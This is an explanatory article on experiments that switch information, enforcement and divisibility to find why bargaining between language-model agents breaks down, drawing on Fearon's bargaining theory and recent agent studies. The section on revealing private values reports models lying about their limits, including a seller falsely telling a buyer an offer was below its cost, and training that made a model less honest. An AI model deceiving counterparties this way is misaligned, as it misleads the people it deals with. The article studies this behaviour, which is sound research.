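# Finding the cause of bargaining failures between AI agents by switching information, enforcement and divisibility

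## Why a failed negotiation does not reveal its own cause

AI agents, programs built on language models that act for a person or a company, can bargain with one another over prices, computing time or the division of a job. Some of these negotiations fail even though a deal would have left both sides better off. Negotiations between people, firms and states fail in the same way, and economists and political scientists have identified a few reasons why. Researchers who study AI agents have an advantage over those who study strikes and wars, because they can reveal each side's private values, make agreements binding, or allow side payments and lotteries, then replay the same negotiation to see whether it still fails.

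A negotiation that ends without a deal has not necessarily failed. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, walking away is the right result. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), a study of language-model agents that negotiate across organisations, counts an impasse as correct when no feasible deal exists and as a "search failure" when one does. It reports a search-failure rate of 102 in 241 for one of its conditions. That rate measures how often the agents missed a feasible deal, but it doesn't show why they missed it.

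Suppose two agents, A and B, schedule jobs for two companies on a shared computing cluster, and a block of processor time worth 100 points to either company becomes free. If the agents can't agree on who gets it, they enter a contest in which each spends 20 points and has an even chance of winning the block. A asks for the whole block. B refuses and asks for the same. A repeats its demand, B ends the negotiation, and they go to the contest. The contest is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 points to each of them, while half the block would have been worth 50.

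At least four different causes could have produced the same transcript. A may have believed that B would lose far more than 20 points in a contest and so would give way to a firm demand, and B had no way to prove otherwise. Or both agents knew everything that mattered, but whichever got its job running first could have locked the other out of the remaining time, with nobody to stop it, so a promise of half the block was worth very little. Perhaps the block could run only one job, and there was nothing to split. Or A may have reasoned badly, never working out that the contest was worth 30 points and that demanding everything would lead to it.

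Records of real negotiations can also mislead. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. In one game the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and every group got its fallback. Anyone who read only the ballots would blame the second representative, even though it had asked for a plan that paid every group more than its fallback.

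### Why a costly contest leaves room for a deal

The standard account of the puzzle comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when they could have reached the same settlement without the losses of war.

Set the value of the disputed prize at 1. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If the two fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B, both greater than zero. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers the deal when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_B. Every share for A between

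p − c_A and p + c_B

thus beats fighting for both. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. Its two ends are the parties' reservation values: the worst deal that each would still prefer to no deal. The interval is c_A + c_B wide, so as long as fighting costs anything, it cannot be empty.

With p = 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A contest leaves the parties with 0.3 each, or 0.6 together, while a deal would leave them with 1 together. The difference of 0.4 is the surplus, the total gain from reaching agreement. The two scheduling agents have these same numbers, and Fearon uses them for two people who divide $100 and can fight over it for $20 each. If A is stronger, with p = 0.7, the range moves up to between 0.5 and 0.9, but its width stays the same. Strength therefore affects who gets what but does not explain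 why there was no deal. For the same reason, "A expected to gain from the contest" does not explain a breakdown, although it is often given as an explanation.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, A has some true probability of winning, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither party likes gambling for its own sake (if they dislike it, the range gets wider). Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

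Later writers on AI have taken up the puzzle in more general terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between future AI systems, defines costly conflict in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* as an outcome to which every agent involved would prefer some alternative. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider mixed-motive settings, where the agents' goals overlap without being identical. They use "conflict" for any outcome in such a setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could do better without any other doing worse. For the two schedulers, every division that hands out all 100 points lies on the frontier, and the contest, at 30 points each, lies well inside it. Conflict in this sense includes bargaining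 breakdowns, overfished lakes, lawsuits and wars.

### Three obstacles that can stop rational parties

If a bargaining range always exists, something must keep the parties from finding a deal within it or agreeing to one. Fearon finds two explanations convincing and considers a third logically sound but weak in practice.

Private information is a fact about values, costs or strength that only one party knows. Suppose that A makes a single demand and B can accept it or fight. If A knows that B's cost of fighting is 0.2, it demands just under 0.7 and B accepts. Now suppose that only B knows its cost, which is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.05 with probability 0.2. A low-cost B will accept no demand above 0.55. A can demand 0.55 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.7 and get 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 on average. A rational A therefore makes the larger demand, and one negotiation in five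 ends in a fight.

B cannot solve the problem by telling A its cost, because a high-cost B gains from claiming a low cost, and so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that when announcements are costless, A makes the same demand whatever B announces (leaving aside equilibria in which A randomises). The breakdown therefore requires both A's ignorance and B's incentive to misrepresent its cost. In a negotiation between software agents, a buying agent might truthfully report that its client will pay at most 60 for a data licence. An agent whose client would pay 90 would also report 60, so the selling agent, which would have accepted 50, holds out for 80 and loses the sale.

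Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied trades in which buyer and seller each keep their value private and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if it must also keep both sides willing to take part, give them reason to be truthful and run without outside money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents leave some gains unrealised. It also cites older research in which human negotiators routinely overlooked available gains. A shortfall in the total could therefore come from private information or from negotiators missing gains they could have had.

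In a commitment problem, a deal that is good for both parties fails because one would later gain by breaking it and the other foresees this. This can happen even when both are fully informed. Suppose A wins with probability p_f if it attacks first and with a lower probability, p_s, if B does. A will leave B alone only if A's share is at least p_f − c_A, and B will leave A alone only if that share is at most p_s + c_B. No deal can therefore hold without outside enforcement if p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B. For example, if fighting costs each side 0.2 and the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, A needs at least 0.55 but B will concede at most 0.45. Both prefer an even split to a fight, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

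Shifting strength has a similar effect. If A will be stronger in later rounds, it cannot bind itself now to modest demands then, and B may do better to fight while its chances are good. In Fearon's repeated version of the game, B attacks at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later and δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.5 and c_B = 0.2, a rise in A's chances to 0.56 is sufficient. The threshold is so low because B pays for the fight once, while the winner keeps the prize in every later round.

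One software agent could hand over its company's test data today in return for half of what the other agent's company will earn from the data next month. Once the second agent has the data, it gains by keeping all the earnings. No court or program will make it pay, so the first agent never sends the data.

The remaining obstacle is indivisibility, which means that the disputed good must go whole to one side, so no split lies in the bargaining range. In the running example, A's share could only be 0 or 1, both of which are outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Two agents might each need exclusive control of the same database for one night, with half the control useless to both. Each would rather risk a contest than go without, and the platform gives the agent that gets the database no way to compensate the other.

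Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He therefore asks what prevents the parties from creating an intermediate settlement. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later argued that a commitment problem prevents it. An experimenter has less reason to worry about how common true indivisibility is, since the rules of a game can impose it.

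### Hostile preferences and incompetence

Fearon set out to explain fights between rational parties that dislike the losses fighting causes. He left aside biased leaders and states that might enjoy fighting for its own sake. It isn't safe to rule out similar biases or motives in AI agents.

Hostile preferences are a willingness to give something up in order to make the other party worse off. They undermine the first step of the argument, that both costs are greater than zero. If each of the two schedulers valued a point lost by its rival as highly as a point gained for itself, the 20 points that each spends on the contest would be offset by the 20 that the other spends, and the bargaining range would close. The contest would still waste 40 points, but neither agent would be worse off by its own preferences. Center on Long-Term Risk allows for this case, warning that conflict that is costly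 by human standards might not be costly by the standards of the AI systems involved.

Incompetence is the failure to find or carry out the choice that best serves the agent's own stated goal. Ali's games look like a fairly clear example. All payoffs were public, the votes were binding, and two of the four plans left all three groups better off, so none of Fearon's obstacles applied. The representative that made the offer could have proposed a plan that gave its own group 57 points. Instead it proposed one that would have given the group 77 but had no chance of passing because of the veto, and the group ended up with 41.

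These distinctions matter because the causes need different remedies. Verified disclosure helps against private information, enforcement against broken promises, and a payment or a lottery against an indivisible prize. None of these remedies makes an agent less spiteful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* says that credible commitment and the disclosure of private information cannot by themselves solve conflict caused by conflict-prone preferences. A developer would have to change those preferences, probably through training.

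The remedy for incompetence is a more capable model, or better tools for the same one. Progress in AI may not remove the other causes. Hammond and colleagues argue that bargaining failures under private information stem from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general advances may leave them in place. In the example above, A's demand of 0.7 caused a fight one time in five, but A had calculated correctly, so a company that replaced it with a stronger model would get the same demand.

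### From removal to cause

An ablation is an experiment that removes one or more components to see what an outcome depended on. Machine-learning researchers use the word for deleting part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. In bargaining experiments, the components are obstacles to agreement. The experimenter removes each with a switch, which is a rule change such as adding a program that carries out whatever the parties agree to.

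One way to test whether an obstacle caused a breakdown is to run the game with the obstacle and then without it, keeping everything else the same. If the breakdown disappears, the obstacle was necessary for it in that game. The obstacle may have caused the breakdown only in combination with something else, and it might have no effect in a game with other payoffs. No transcript can show that an obstacle was necessary, because a transcript records only what happened, and the question is what would have happened without the obstacle.

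Keeping everything else the same takes more care than it may seem to. In his first experiment with binding votes, Ali showed one copy of the proposing model how many groups would gain under each plan, and also reminded it that an offer needed three yes votes. A second copy saw neither. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 1 in 60 games to 37 in 60, but either the counts or the reminder could have caused the increase. So he ran 60 new games in which both copies got the reminder and only one got the counts. Agreements rose from 6 without the counts to 31 with them. In 26 games the deal passed only with the counts, and in one it passed only without them.

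Unlike the first comparison, the second supports the causal claim that the lack of a simple tally of public numbers blocked many of the deals, at least for this model in these games. It is also evidence against spite, since a proposer that wanted to harm the others would have had little reason to change its offer after seeing the tally. But it does not show how the model used the number; as Ali points out, the proposer might have worked out how the others would vote, or merely picked a plan marked with a three. The missing tally was also at most part of the problem, because 28 of the 60 games failed under both conditions, including one with the same payoffs as the vetoed deal described earlier.

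Language models sample their answers, so the same game played twice can end differently under the same rules. The comparison therefore has to be between rates of breakdown over many games. If removing one obstacle leaves the rate unchanged, the result is harder to interpret, because a second obstacle may be enough to prevent a deal. Testing the switches one at a time cannot rule that out.

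## Building a baseline game whose failures can be explained

The baseline is the version of the game with all the obstacles in place. Every later comparison is between the baseline's breakdown rate and the rate in another cell (one combination of switch settings), so a flaw in the baseline spoils all of them.

### The rules of the running example

The two schedulers faced fixed odds and knew each other's costs. From here on, A and B play a harder version of their dispute that includes all three obstacles.

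A and B both want a prize worth 100 points to each of them. If they fight over it now, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they fight later, A has a 90% chance. Fighting costs A 20 points, and both know this. It costs B either 5 points, with probability 0.4, or 40 points, with probability 0.6. B knows its own cost, while A knows only the probabilities. A game runs in this order:

1. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer that names who will get the prize.
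2. B either fights at even odds or waits.
3. If B waits, A's chance of winning a fight rises to 90%.
4. A either keeps the terms it offered or rewrites them.
5. B either accepts the terms as they now stand or fights at the worse odds. If B accepts, the program that runs the game hands over the prize.

Worked out as for the two schedulers, the average payoffs from a fight are:

| | A | B, if its cost is 5 | B, if its cost is 40 |
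|---|---|---|---|
| Fight before the shift | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Fight after the shift | 70 | 5 | −30 |

Once A is stronger, its best move is to claim the prize, whatever it promised. B would get 5 points at most by waiting, so a rational B fights straight away, however many points fighting uses up, and bargaining should break down in every baseline game.

In the baseline, A and B cannot split the prize, and neither can pay the other for it. In the cells that allow side payments, the payment is transferred at the end, together with the prize. If A could pay B before the shift, B would hold something that A could not take back, so the payment would partly substitute for enforcement. The experimenter could then not tell which obstacle the payment had removed.

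### What the baseline has to get right

The experimenter has to know exactly what each outcome is worth to each side. Records of real conflicts rarely show this, and as Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, no two wars differ in only one variable. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and pays participants in proportion to what they earn in the game. Language models aren't paid, so the experimenter has to state the payoffs in the prompt and ask the agent to pursue them.

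Liang and Xu (2026) built such a game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, with a manufacturer selling to a retailer. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, the buyer resells it for 60, and the two bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The seller's profit is the payment minus 30 for each unit, and the buyer's is its expected sales revenue minus the payment, so the value of any contract to each side can be calculated. In the main part of the study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of itself, in 2,160 negotiations altogether.

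Exact payoffs are of little use if nobody can tell what the agents agreed to. Liang and Xu let the agents send messages alongside their formal offers and had another model extract the final terms from the conversation. A second model checked 300 negotiations and confirmed every verdict on whether there was a deal. But in four contracts across the whole study, one negotiating model had written a price per unit where the total payment belonged. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a stricter arrangement, in which agents use one set of software commands to make and answer offers and another to chat, so a price mentioned in passing never counts as an offer. In the running example, A's offer can be a field that accepts only "A" or "B".

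Every game in the baseline should also have a surplus. In the running example, A and B together have 100 points if they avoid a fight. If they fight, they have 75 when B's cost is low and 40 when it is high, so a fight wastes either 25 or 60 points, with an average of 46. The baseline rules give them no way to share the points a fight would waste, but a fight still counts as a breakdown because a deal that both prefer exists when all the switches are on.

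*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* instead draws the private values so that about 35% of its games offer no worthwhile trade. These games are useful for finding agents that accept bad deals. GPT-4.1, selling to OpenAI's o3, accepted a loss in 11.5% of them. But refusing to trade in such a game is correct, so these games belong in a separate batch.

The agents must know what happens if they don't agree. Liang and Xu set this fallback at zero for both sides. Their printed prompts give the seller a figure for each side's fallback, but tell the buyer only that its profit without a deal is its "outside option". A buyer that guessed its fallback wrongly could turn down a good contract for a reason unrelated to private information. In the running example, both prompts state the odds before and after the shift, A's cost, and the two possible costs of B with their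 probabilities. The experimenter could also calculate the values of a fight and print them in the prompts. That might help a weak model, as Ali's tally did, so every cell has to use the same version.

For each cell, the experimenter should then write down what rational players would do, because without that baseline nobody can tell whether the agents were slow to settle. Liang and Xu calculated a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for each of their 16 conditions, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each side's strategy is the best available given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the offers it has seen. Rational players would settle in the first round if the buyer opened and by the second if the seller did, for an average of 1.25 rounds. The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds.

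It is best to write predictions before collecting the data, because reasons for a result are easy to think of afterwards. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered theirs for an experiment in which closer economic ties enlarge the surplus but speed up a shift in power. They expect a medium level of integration to lead to war and a high level to keep the peace by making severe sanctions a credible threat.

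Finally, bargaining has to break down often in the baseline. Of Liang and Xu's 2,160 negotiations, only 24 ended without a deal. Their game suited their questions, but it would be nearly useless as a baseline for an ablation because even a perfect switch could prevent only those 24 failures. The five models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile trades, which doesn't leave much more room for improvement. The running example should produce more failures because rational players would always fight in it, but actual agents may not, so it needs a pilot.

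### When an obstacle is present but has no effect

An experiment with students in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) shows how a game can contain an obstacle that causes no breakdowns. Two players divide 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. In each stage, the "rising" player makes an offer, and the "declining" player accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight in either stage takes all 20 tokens, including any already divided, and fighting costs each player 5 tokens. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second. The rising player also announces its planned second-stage offer but can change it later.

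Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, and fighting later is worth only 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1. Once the declining player has accepted a decent first offer, it has no reason to fight in the second stage, so the rising player can keep all of the second 10 tokens. The most the rising player can credibly offer is the first 10, which is less than 11, so a rational declining player fights. If the declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70%, fighting is worth 9, so an offer of 9 is enough and there should be no war.

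The students fought in the first stage of 56.6% of games in the version where theory predicts war every time, and of 41.0% in the version where it predicts no war. The difference was in the predicted direction but far smaller than predicted. An experimenter can therefore use the rational prediction to identify which obstacle should matter, but not to estimate how often bargaining between real players will break down.

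Abbink and colleagues then went back to the 80% chance and changed the cost of fighting:

| Cost of fighting | Value of fighting at once | Rational prediction | First-stage fights | First-stage fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |

In all three versions, strength shifts by the same amount and the rising player is equally free to break its word. But at a cost of 9, the declining player doesn't need to rely on a promise, because the first 10 tokens are worth more to it than a fight. When the rising player offered all 10, wars nearly disappeared. Experience may explain some of this, since such offers became more common in later rounds, when there was little fighting anyway. An experimenter who chose this version as a baseline and then made promises binding would see little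 change, and might wrongly conclude that the players would have no trouble with commitment in other games.

Private information can also exist without causing fights. Suppose A and B could split the prize under binding terms, and B's cost was 5 or 8 rather than 5 or 40. If A offered 45 points, B would accept whatever its cost, and A would keep 55. If A offered 42, B would accept only if its cost was 8, and A would get 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 30 = 46.8 on average. A rational A would therefore offer 45, and there would be no fights for disclosure to prevent. With costs of 5 and 40, each of the three obstacles causes some fights between rational players on its own.

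An obstacle that matters may still account for only some of the fights. When Abbink and colleagues made the second-stage offer binding at a cost of 5, the rate of first-stage fights fell from 56.6% to 44.3%, although theory predicted peace. In 42.2% of these games, the rising player offered less than 11 tokens over the two stages, which was too little, and 59.8% of those offers led to a fight. But 31.8% of the sufficient offers also led to a fight. The fights after low offers could come from rising players who miscalculated or gambled, but the fights after sufficient offers are harder to explain by the rising player's mistakes. In those games, the declining player might have disliked the split or not understood what a fight was worth.

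### Messages, roles and prompts

Some features of the game leave the rational prediction unchanged but still affect how often people fight. When Abbink and colleagues let the players exchange free messages for two minutes before each game, the rate of first-stage fights fell from 56.6% to 28.9%, a bigger drop than binding offers produced. The rising player's announced plan had no detectable effect. Free chat seems to have helped the players settle on an equal split. With chat, the declining player turned down an offer of 5 tokens 31.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% without it. Keeping the same two people together for all 20 rounds also reduced fighting, to 37.4%.

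Every cell must therefore use the same number of messages and the same message format, either free text or a form. The running example needs no messages beyond the offer and the replies. Each game should also start with fresh copies of the agents, with no memory of earlier games.

A game with several rounds of offers needs a round limit, which can itself cause failures. Liang and Xu stopped negotiations after ten rounds, and all 24 of their failures reached that limit. Some of these pairs might have agreed in an eleventh round. If many pilot games run out of rounds, the limit is too tight. A looser limit makes each game more expensive and gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake. The single offer in the running example avoids the problem.

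A always makes that offer, mainly to keep the prediction manageable. Only B knows its cost, so if B made the offer, A could try to infer the cost from it, and B would take that into account. Liang and Xu had to derive a separate equilibrium for the games in which their informed buyer moved first. The order made little difference to their agents' results, though, with buyers getting 54.1% of the surplus when they moved first and 52.8% when they didn't.

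Which model played which role mattered more. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, swapping the buyer and the seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. If the running example pairs two different models, each should play A in half of the games. Otherwise one model's bad habit could look like an effect of the role.

The baseline should use two live models, because a breakdown between two agents may depend on one of them misjudging an offer or distrusting a promise. B could instead be a program that follows a fixed rule, like the scripted counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* (2026). The experimenter would then know that any change in the results came from A, but a script misjudges offers or distrusts promises only if someone has written that into it.

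The prompt should tell each agent to maximise its own payoff, as Liang and Xu's prompts did ("Maximize your effective utility"). Without this instruction, an agent that gives the prize away may be trying to be fair or to please whoever reads the transcript. The payoff table would then not describe the agent's goals, and predictions based on it would mean little.

Telling an agent to maximise its own points may hide a spiteful or generous tendency that it would show under a real user's vaguer instructions. A smaller set of games without that sentence, reported separately, can show how much the results depend on it. The agent also may not follow the instruction. Liang and Xu's prompts told the agents not to accept a loss, yet 19.2% of games between the weakest tier of models ended in a loss for one side.

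The prompt should contain as little as possible beyond the rules, the payoffs and the objective. Liang and Xu told both agents that the proposer gets the larger share of the surplus. The prompts in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* went further and included tactical advice, such as opening with an aggressive offer. If an agent follows that advice and the negotiation fails, the prompt may have caused the failure.

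A good prompt and protocol don't ensure that the results hold for every model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that negotiation results can depend on the model and on how the experimenter configures the software around it, so the study runs the same protocol on two models, which is a sensible minimum.

### Why the deal rate is not enough

The simplest way to score a negotiation is to record whether it ended in a deal, but this can miss most of the lost surplus. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of games, yet they lost 4.56% of the surplus that the best contracts would have produced. Only 1.11 percentage points of this came from failed negotiations. Another 0.56 points came from deals in which one side accepted a loss, and 2.89 from otherwise acceptable contracts for too many or too few units.

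The agents lost much more to delay. Liang and Xu told them that their payoffs would shrink with every extra round, at separate rates for buyer and seller. After this discount, the agents kept 66.2% of the available surplus, while rational players would have kept 96.4%. The size of the gap depends on the chosen rates, and Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay costs a real firm. The deal rate does not reflect this loss. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached a deal in every game and captured 98.7% of the surplus before the discount, but only 50.8% after it, the lowest of the nine models.

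The running example has no bargaining delay, but the deal rate can still mislead. In 100 typical games, B's cost is low (5) in 40 games and high (40) in the other 60. If B fights only in the 40 low-cost games, the fights waste 40 × 25 = 1,000 points. If B instead fights in 40 of the high-cost games, the fights waste 40 × 60 = 2,400 points. The deal rate is 60% in both cases, so the experimenter should report the points lost per game alongside the breakdown rate.

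Neither figure shows whether one side got a bad deal. Suppose B's cost of fighting is 40, A claims the whole prize, and B gives in without a fight. No points are wasted, but B gets nothing, when it could have expected 10 from fighting at once. The experimenter therefore needs a separate count of agents that accept less than their reservation value. Recording when each fight took place also helps, because a fight after the shift wastes as many points as an earlier one but shows that B was willing to wait.

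The baseline could include a test of whether the agents understood the game. Abbink and colleagues had their students take a quiz on the rules before starting. An agent could likewise answer questions about what a fight is worth to each side, although a right answer wouldn't prove that it used this knowledge when it played. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this when they traded concessions. The questions should go to separate copies of the model, since an agent that has just calculated the value of a fight may play differently from one that hasn't.

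## Revealing private values

In the baseline, B knows whether a fight would cost it 5 points or 40, and A doesn't. Turning on the information switch gives A that figure before it makes its offer. To work out what this should change, suppose the other two switches are already on, so A's terms are binding and A can pay B for giving up the prize. B's private cost is then the only obstacle to a deal.

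### What rational players would do

A's offer is now a number of points for B, and A keeps the rest of the 100. B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much as fighting at once, which is 45 points when its cost is 5 and 10 points when its cost is 40. (At exactly 45 or 10, B is indifferent, so a careful A would add a point.) If A offers 45, B accepts whatever its cost, and A gets 55 for certain. If A offers 10, only a high-cost B accepts, and A's average payoff is

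0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

If A is rational, it therefore offers 10, and 40% of games break down. These breakdowns all involve a low-cost B, so each wastes 25 points, and the average loss is 10 points per game. Once A knows B's cost, it offers 45 to a low-cost B and 10 to a high-cost B, and no game breaks down.

A's average payoff rises from 66 to 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 90 = 76, while B's stays at 24. A gets all 10 points that were previously lost to fights. B gains nothing from the disclosure, so the experimenter can't count on B to disclose truthfully by choice.

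### What to reveal, and in what form

The private fact in a bargaining game can be what the deal is worth to a party, what it costs them to supply, what they could get elsewhere, or how strong they are. The experimenter has to reveal everything that affects the reservation value. If a buying agent's client would pay 90 for a data licence but a rival seller has quoted 70 for the same data, the buyer's limit is 70, so revealing only the 90 would mislead the seller.

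Revealing strength takes more care than revealing costs, because strength affects both sides' reservation values. In the running example, B's cost of fighting affects only B's reservation value. If the private fact were instead the odds of winning, revealing that A's chance was 60% rather than 50% would lower B's reservation value by 10 points and raise A's by 10. A would learn about both values, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether A changed its offer because of its own value or B's.

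It is best to reveal the fact in the form its owner has it, such as "B's cost of fighting is 40". Telling A that "B will accept any offer above 10" would also do A's arithmetic for it, much as Ali's tally did for the proposing model, so a fall in breakdowns could come from the missing fact or from the help with arithmetic. The two possible costs and their probabilities should stay in the prompt in every cell, so that only the disclosure changes.

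Disclosure can also be partial. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of disclosure for a buyer and a seller bargaining over a single item. Each agent knows its own figure, which is the seller's cost or the buyer's value, and knows that the computer drew both figures from the range 20 to 100. At the lowest level, it knows nothing more. At the coarse level, the prompt adds that a verifier has confirmed that a mutually profitable price exists. At the full level, the prompt gives both figures. In other versions, only one side receives the exact figures.

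### Each side must know what the other knows

Suppose the experimenter gives A the figure but doesn't tell B. If there is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a rational B has no reason to care what A knows, because B can only accept or fight. When the sides exchange several offers, B's beliefs about what A knows can determine how long B holds out.

Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, analysed a game in which a seller keeps naming prices until the buyer accepts one. Say the item costs the seller nothing and is worth either 100 or 40 to the buyer. Earlier theory predicts that if the seller doesn't know which, and both sides know this, they will agree almost at once when the seller can make offers in quick succession. In Feinberg and Skrzypacz's game, the seller may instead know that the buyer's value is 100, and the buyer is unsure whether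 the seller knows.

An informed seller would hold out for a price near 100. An uninformed seller could copy it and would get nearly 100 from a high-value buyer and 40 from a low-value one. If the two types of buyer are equally likely, that averages 70, which is the entire expected gain from trade. But a high-value buyer could also stall, pretending to be a low-value one in the hope that the seller was uninformed and would soon drop to 40. If agreement came quickly, the two sides together would expect more than the trade is worth, which is impossible, so some of the value must be lost to delay. The proof covers a class of equilibria that restrict what players believe after unexpected moves. The delay vanishes if even the better-informed seller is slightly unsure of the buyer's value. An experimenter who tells the buyer that the seller "may or may not" know its value unintentionally creates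 the conditions for this delay.

An experiment with people shows how much the announcement can matter. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, wanted to separate the effects of giving specific information to specific bargainers. Two players divided a set of lottery tickets, and each ticket raised its holder's chance of winning a personal prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. Some players learned the other's prize and some didn't. In half of the conditions, the instructions also made it public who would learn what. Stanford's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of games that ended without agreement:

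| Who knew both prizes | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

When a public announcement told everyone who knew what, revealing both prizes raised disagreement only from 14% to 17%. Without the announcement, revealing them raised it from 8% to 26%. The players received the same facts about the prizes in both cases, so an experimenter who skipped the announcement would have judged disclosure much more harmful.

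Neither column shows disclosure reducing disagreement. In experiments of this kind, players who didn't know each other's prizes settled close to an equal split of the tickets, while a $5 player who knew both often wanted more than half. Knowing the prizes gave the players a second idea of fairness to argue over, which was to equalise average winnings at $4 each by giving the $5 player 80% of the tickets. Standard theory predicted no effect from disclosure, because the other player's prize doesn't change what a ticket is worth to a selfish player.

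Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Experimenters approximate this in the laboratory by announcing the fact in public. With language models, the experimenter can put the same text in both prompts: "B's cost in this game is 40. Both players see this sentence." In the cells with the switch off, both prompts would instead contain "Only B knows its cost in this game. Both players see this sentence."

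### Why the agents' own claims are no substitute

The agents can't reliably learn each other's values just by talking, although that would be simpler. A high-cost B gains from claiming a low cost, so A can't trust its claim, and language models do make misleading claims. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint of their prices as soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. Depending on the condition, both sides knew the other's limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. Each of five models played 80 games under each condition.

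GPT-5.2 was given both sides' true limits and rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 meant lying, 1 meant misleading with technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full candour even against the agent's own interest. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, slightly more trusting than neutral. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five negotiators, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but all five models scored well below the midpoint for honesty. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

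Training can make agents less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. If a study relied on agents' own claims about their values, the information switch would therefore work less well for some models than for others.

The misleading claims didn't win a larger share of the surplus, though. When only the seller knew both limits, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer got 70% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller got 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side made concessions towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. The claims also caused few breakdowns, since every model reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games under every condition. Deals were easy to reach because a price of $2.10 suited any pair, as the seller's limit for rice always lay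 between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The study is good evidence about what agents claim and how they divide a surplus, but it can't show how often private values prevent a deal.

Erdogan and colleagues recorded a negotiation that broke down after the seller made a false claim about its cost. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. In its private reasoning, the seller calculated a profit of 2.6 at that price, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably a little above 25 and offered 26. The seller rejected that offer too, in the last message, and both got nothing.

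People also resist telling the truth about their values. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes experiments from 2004 in which Parco and Rapoport offered bargainers a bonus meant to make honesty worthwhile. The bonus produced more agreements, but far fewer than theory predicted, because the players still misstated their values.

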